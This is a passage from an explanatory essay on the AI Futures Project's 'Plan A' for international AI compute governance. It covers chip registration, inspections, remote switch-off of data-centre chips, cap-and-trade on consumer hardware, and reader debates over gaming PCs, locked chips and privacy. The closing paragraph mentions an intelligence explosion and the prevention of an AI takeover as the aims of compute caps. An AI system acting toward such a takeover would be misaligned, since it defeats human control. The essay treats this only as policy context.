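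A strict limit could also change how quickly people learn to use ordinary hardware. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that leading developers now have little reason to look for ways around specialised chips, and that regulation would give them one. Epoch AI likewise expects frontier companies to ignore training over the internet because they can afford better data centres. A ban would remove that option, but it would also eliminate the legal market for the resulting models and most of the research funding that depends on it. Today's small decentralised training runs took place under neither condition, so they are weak evidence of what people could achieve with home computers if they couldn't use large data centres.

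## AI 2040's Plan A and the dispute over home computers

Plan A accepts that home computers could eventually become dangerous. If the hardware in a university department were enough to train a dangerous AI, neither the United States nor China could be sure the other wasn't hiding a few such machines, and an agreement based on mutual inspection would fail. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason for completing the plan within a few decades. Plan A would put strict controls on AI chips from the start but leave consumer hardware alone unless its production grew too fast. That condition led to a long argument about whether the plan would end home-built gaming PCs.

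The AI Futures Project presents Plan A mainly as a recommendation. In its scenario, the two governments reach agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed some of the text but isn't one of its six authors. He speaks only for himself when he defends the plan.

### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose Google wants to buy 10,000 AI chips under the rules that Alexander describes. Google and the factory that makes the chips would both have to register with the government and accept inspections. Google would need permission to resell any of the chips, and would have to keep them in a registered data centre with strong protection against cyber-attack. If it trained AI models there, it would have to publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that the chips were running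 the code it had declared.

The American and Chinese governments could each send auditors to the other country's data centres. Other auditors would watch the chip factories to make sure that new chips went only to approved sites.

The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government stop them at any time. One possible design is a chip that needs a new digital permit from each government every few days and shuts down if either permit does not arrive. China and the United States could then each stop the other's AI data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The software may not be ready when the agreement begins, so Alexander expects cruder switches at first. He describes the switch only for chips in data centres. A home computer would keep working, but its owner might lose access to online chatbots.

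### Nearly every chip, under a rising ceiling

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored and prohibit large training runs. Under Plan A, by contrast, the two governments would try to bring every AI chip into an inspected data centre, though they would expect to miss about 1.5 per cent. Companies could keep training more capable models in those data centres.

As written, Plan A is the stricter proposal for someone with a single H100 at home. Yudkowsky and Soares would let the owner keep the chip unmonitored, as would the MIRI draft. Plan A's stated aim is to move all existing AI chips to inspected sites, and Alexander's summary mentions no exemption for small owners. Officials would have little reason to search for one chip, though, since the AI Futures Project thinks the agreement could survive half a million hidden H100-equivalents.

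Companies in the inspected data centres would share a limit on how capable their models could be. The two countries would raise it together in the early 2030s and hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They would then spend roughly ten years using those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The number of chips would grow too. In the scenario, the participating countries let their production of computing power grow at most fourfold a year, and the US cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 160 times the world's entire stock in mid-2026. That is nearly 15 H100-equivalents for every American, just under the MIRI draft's limit for one unmonitored cluster.

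Plan A also favours improving AI through larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because algorithms spread easily and the plan would make AI research public anyway. Home users could read how the leading companies train their models but would lack the hardware to copy them. The gap in computing power between homes and data centres therefore matters more under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, which would restrict the research as well.

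### The condition on consumer hardware

Plan A would place no restrictions on phones, laptops or gaming PCs at present. According to Alexander, Plan A suggests that measures "might be necessary" if production of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double. Governments could then set up cap-and-trade, limiting total production and letting manufacturers buy and sell permits for shares of it. Or they could have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that people can't use them to train AI. They could also combine the two, with permits for ordinary chips and no limit on redesigned ones.

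The worry is that someone could quietly gather enough home hardware for a frontier training run. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take 5 to 10 per cent of today's phones and computers. If there were ten times as many of the same machines, 0.5 to 1 per cent would be enough, and owners would be less likely to notice.

It isn't clear whether "twice" refers to the number of machines or to their computing power. Alexander writes about the production of laptops and phones, but he estimates its growth by comparing computing power. If the limit applies to computing power, buyers could reach it without buying more machines than they do now, because new models are faster. At their recent rate of improvement, top gaming cards will double in speed by about early 2033.

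Alexander expects consumer hardware to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s even without an economic boom. He also suggests that governments might be able to skip the measures if there is no boom. These two statements are hard to reconcile because the scenario runs until 2040.

An economic boom would bring the measures on consumer hardware sooner. The scenario includes years in which the economy more than doubles, and a dividend for every citizen that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People with that much money would presumably buy more computers. If Plan A went as described, governments would therefore probably need these measures.

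Under cap-and-trade, buyers would notice mainly the price. Let r be the amount people would buy at the normal price divided by the amount the permits allow, and let e be the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The price then rises to

normal price × r^(1 ÷ e)

If people wanted three times today's output and the permits allowed twice, r would be 1.5. With e at 1, a $2,000 graphics card would cost $3,000. If buyers were half as sensitive to price, with e at 0.5, it would cost $4,500.

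The effect on gamers would also depend on whether officials counted devices or TPP. A permit for each device would add the same amount to the price of a laptop and a gaming card. Permits based on TPP would fit the purpose better, but an RTX 5090 has about 21 times the TPP of the laptop in the earlier comparison, so permits that added $20 to the laptop's price would add about $420 to the card's.

### The reaction over gaming PCs

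A reader of Astral Codex Ten counted about 250 posts on Data Secrets Lox, an unofficial forum for the blog's readers, on how Plan A might stop people from building gaming PCs. The reader found roughly one post pointing out that the rules would not affect consumer graphics cards. Someone else replied with a quote of the passage on cap-and-trade and redesigned chips, and said the dystopian rules were just not necessary this year. Another commenter said that under the plan their husband could never again buy a useful home computer.

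Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, had told Semafor for *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the group would probably annoy people "due to clumsy framing".

People who mistook the eight-GPU limit for a ban on gaming rigs in 2025 had overlooked the exemption for monitored chips and were thinking of the wrong kind of GPU. Plan A, by contrast, does contain a passage about consumer hardware, which its critics can cite. Under that passage, the best graphics cards might cost more or be worse at AI, but people could still put a graphics card in a PC they had built. Critics therefore go too far when they say it would end home-built PCs.

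### Alexander's defence

Alexander answers that nobody would take away existing laptops or phones, or require a licence to buy new ones. He offers price as a simple test of whether the main rules apply. He puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. Epoch AI's estimate is nearer $25,000, and the test will become less reliable as old data-centre chips reach the second-hand market. He says that if governments later limited consumer hardware, buyers would "just pay the tax".

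His claim about licences holds for the measures he describes. A cap on production reduces risk by limiting the total, so officials wouldn't need to know who bought each machine.

Alexander compares the rules on AI chips to American controls on the anxiety drug Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. The factories register and accept inspections. Pharmacies do the same, must show that they are secure, and enter each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people never notice the system. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

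The comparison with medicine rules suits chip factories and data centres, but it is less reassuring about home computers because those rules cover the product all the way to the patient. The US government also limits how much amphetamine, the active ingredient in Adderall, manufacturers may produce each year. Cap-and-trade for consumer chips would be more like that limit than like the rules for Xanax. Since 2022, there have been long periods when patients struggled to get Adderall, though the production limit is only one of the suggested causes.

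Alexander lists three drawbacks. One is heavier regulation of the chip industry, which he roughly guesses would move from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance. His own estimate was a rise from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. He also guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. He estimates that computing power gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, so a 5 per cent increase would cancel only about seven weeks of that decline.

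That guess seems to include the cost of paperwork and inspections but not the price of scarce permits. In the scenario, manufacturers want to make far more robots and chips than the caps allow, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Buyers of AI chips would have to pay for permits too.

Another drawback is the tax on consumer hardware, which Alexander expects to last only until manufacturers can design chips that are useless for AI.

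The remaining drawback would probably affect home users first. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody would search home computers for existing models, but home users would get no new ones from the big developers. Alexander replies that companies might stop releasing them anyway. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on one might not give it away.

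Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms instead. That would help other companies with large data centres but do little for someone with one graphics card. Alexander accepts that the ban would be a real loss of freedom, and he worries that a government might adopt it without requiring companies to publish their algorithms.

He also thinks critics apply a double standard. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already requires exporters to check their customers and have an outside laboratory test the chips, and he saw none of Plan A's critics call that rule dystopian. But the rule covers only certain exports, while Plan A would also apply to AI chips inside the United States.

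### Whether a chip can draw graphics but not train AI

Alexander's answer relies on manufacturers being able to design consumer chips that can't train AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that they could, because graphics and AI are both mostly linear algebra, the multiplying and adding of large tables of numbers, and a chip can't detect what the numbers represent. The reader could imagine a chip that was inefficient at AI, but taking this too far would also slow down graphics. Blocking AI completely would require something in the machine to monitor what its owner was doing.

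Other readers replied that AI needs a narrower kind of linear algebra than graphics does. One of them, who said they were not an expert, believed that games need a chip to multiply matrices in blocks of 4 × 4 × 16, while an H100 can use blocks of 16 × 16 × 16. The small block does 256 multiplications on 128 numbers, or two per number, while the large one does 4,096 on 512 numbers, or eight per number. A chip limited to the small blocks would have to fetch about four times as many numbers for the same work, which would slow training but not prevent it.

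Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D, its card for China, slower at AI while keeping it good for games, but the card kept about 71 per cent of the full model's TPP. Plan A might need a far larger cut. If sales of consumer chips grew tenfold and governments wanted to limit their combined AI speed to twice today's level, each new chip could have only a fifth of the AI speed of a current one.

Nvidia has also tried to block Ethereum mining. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that detected mining and ran it at about half speed. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the others. The limit hardly affected gamers, but it lasted little more than a year against people with a financial reason to remove it.

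Manufacturers would face a further difficulty if buyers wanted to run AI models on their own phones and laptops, because running a model and training one consist mainly of the same multiplications. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token. A chip that worked only with very low-precision numbers could run a finished model but would struggle to train one. However, developers are learning to train models at lower precision, so that restriction might not last.

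Supporters of the plan only need home training to be too slow or expensive to be worth attempting. One reader argued that using only graphics cards already makes training about ten times as expensive. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips trained large models about three times as fast as graphics cards in 2025, which suggests a smaller gap. Another reader thought today's gap was irrelevant because governments would redesign consumer chips only if home hardware became good enough to be dangerous.

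### Whether the limits would spread

A critic in the same discussion described how a narrow rule could become a broad one. Officials define an AI chip by a threshold, and manufacturers design the most capable chip they can just below it. That chip becomes the cheapest way to train AI, so officials have to extend the rule. To avoid repeating this, they word the new version so broadly that it covers almost any computer.

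Nvidia's H800 and H20 support the first half of this argument. But the Bureau of Industry and Security kept an exemption for most gaming cards when it tightened the US export rules, and in January 2026 it relaxed those rules for the H200.

Plan A might create more pressure than the export rules have. If AI chips needed expensive permits and consumer chips needed none, every manufacturer would have a reason to sell AI computing power as consumer hardware. Officials would then have to keep changing the threshold or require permits for consumer chips too.

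One of the plan's defenders replied that laws often draw arbitrary lines. US food regulators accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and nobody needs a surveillance state to enforce that limit. The critic answered that no one earns money by selling apple butter with more hair, whereas a chip company profits from making its chips as close to the limit as it can. A second defender suggested setting the limit far above ordinary products. That would work for the speed of links between chips but not for processing speed.

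Plan A would regulate much more than chips. The participating countries would also cap robot production and confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones under inspection. Plan A proposes these limits openly, so they aren't an example of a rule expanding by stealth. But anyone who accepted Plan A for its chip rules would also be accepting controls on a large part of future industry.

In his introduction to the plan, Alexander replies that the agreement should achieve its aims before home hardware becomes a serious problem. He thinks stopping technical progress altogether could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which he wants to avoid. But the agreement might last longer than he hopes. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, write that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still didn't know how to make more powerful AI safe. Consumer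 chips would keep improving in the meantime, and governments would come under more pressure to limit them.

### Control over one's own computer

Some people object to locked hardware even if the lock never affects what they do. One reader of Astral Codex Ten buys AMD graphics cards partly because Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining, and doesn't want anyone else to control what a home computer can do. Another would rather go back to the hardware of 10 or 20 years ago than own a newer chip with some functions disabled.

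A defender of the plan answered that very few people would lose anything they valued, and added that anyone who believes superintelligence endangers humanity should put that concern before their hobbies. Another reader thought this missed the point, because Alexander had argued that the rules were not a surveillance state, not that they were a regrettable necessity. If the rules restrict people in ways they care about, it is fair to say so even if the restrictions are worth it.

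How much control owners lose would depend on how the lock works. If a manufacturer leaves out the fast AI circuits, the owner still decides how to use everything the chip can do. If software checks for AI training and stops it, the manufacturer has to keep some control after the sale, and would probably have to send updates whenever people found a way around the check. Alexander's term "non-AI-capable chips" could cover both designs.

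The combined measure would at least leave ordinary chips on sale. Most people would buy the cheaper locked version of a computer, but someone who wanted an unlocked one could buy it at a price that included the permit. Hobbyists who could afford that price would keep their access, though many others would be priced out.

The reader who once built a home computer from old server parts proposed a different limit, under which governments would regulate only hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary 120-volt American socket. Two H100s draw 1,400 watts, so a machine with two of them would come close to the socket's limit. One of the Blackwell GPUs in a GB200 system draws up to 1,200 watts and does the work of about two and a half H100s. The amount of computing power allowed at home would therefore rise as chips became more efficient, which is what the reader wants. The amount of hardware that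 Plan A's inspectors couldn't track would also grow.

### What inspectors would learn about users

Monitoring data centres also raises a privacy problem. People ask AI services about their health, legal troubles and relationships, and they will have to rely on data centres even more if locked home computers fall behind. Inspectors who could see all large-scale AI use would have access to these private conversations, even if they were only looking for illegal training.

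The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that inspections would reveal what everyone was doing and the strongest governments would then impose their will. In the Plan A scenario, countries ban a training practice everywhere if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. Such a vote does not protect a company or private user whose work the strongest governments dislike.

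Alexander replies that companies would publish only basic facts about their operations. Plan A also calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, which would prevent companies from storing users' conversations. He considers this better than current practice. OpenAI's staff, for example, could read what users wrote. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in Canada, and the company decided not to.

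A ban on storing conversations would leave no archive for governments to search, but it could hinder inspections, because inspectors need users' questions to rerun a sample of a data centre's jobs. A company would have to keep some conversations, perhaps encrypted, long enough for inspectors to test them.

A former adviser on US chip controls has argued that no known technique can isolate only the dangerous uses of AI chips while preserving privacy. The monitoring methods described earlier support this claim. Slowing the links between racks also hinders harmless training, repeating jobs reveals their contents, and zero-knowledge proofs still need far too much computing power for routine use.

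Researchers are trying to fill the gap. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI, proposes a privacy-preserving system that owners could add to existing data centres. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its flaws, so it doesn't yet refute the adviser's argument.

Chip monitoring could also give one government too much power over AI companies. A commenter on *AI 2040*, the post in which AI Futures Project announced Plan A, thought that a government convinced of the danger would probably take over the AI companies outright. AI Futures Project hopes for the opposite and predicts that under Plan A, by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. But a complete register of chips and a means of switching them off would also help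 a government that wanted to seize control.

Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, have since suggested a less intrusive first step in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power between different kinds of work, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 19 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 per cent for research to make its models more capable. The published figures would reveal nothing about individual customers, although the auditor might need to see more.

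Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on this research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable system, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.
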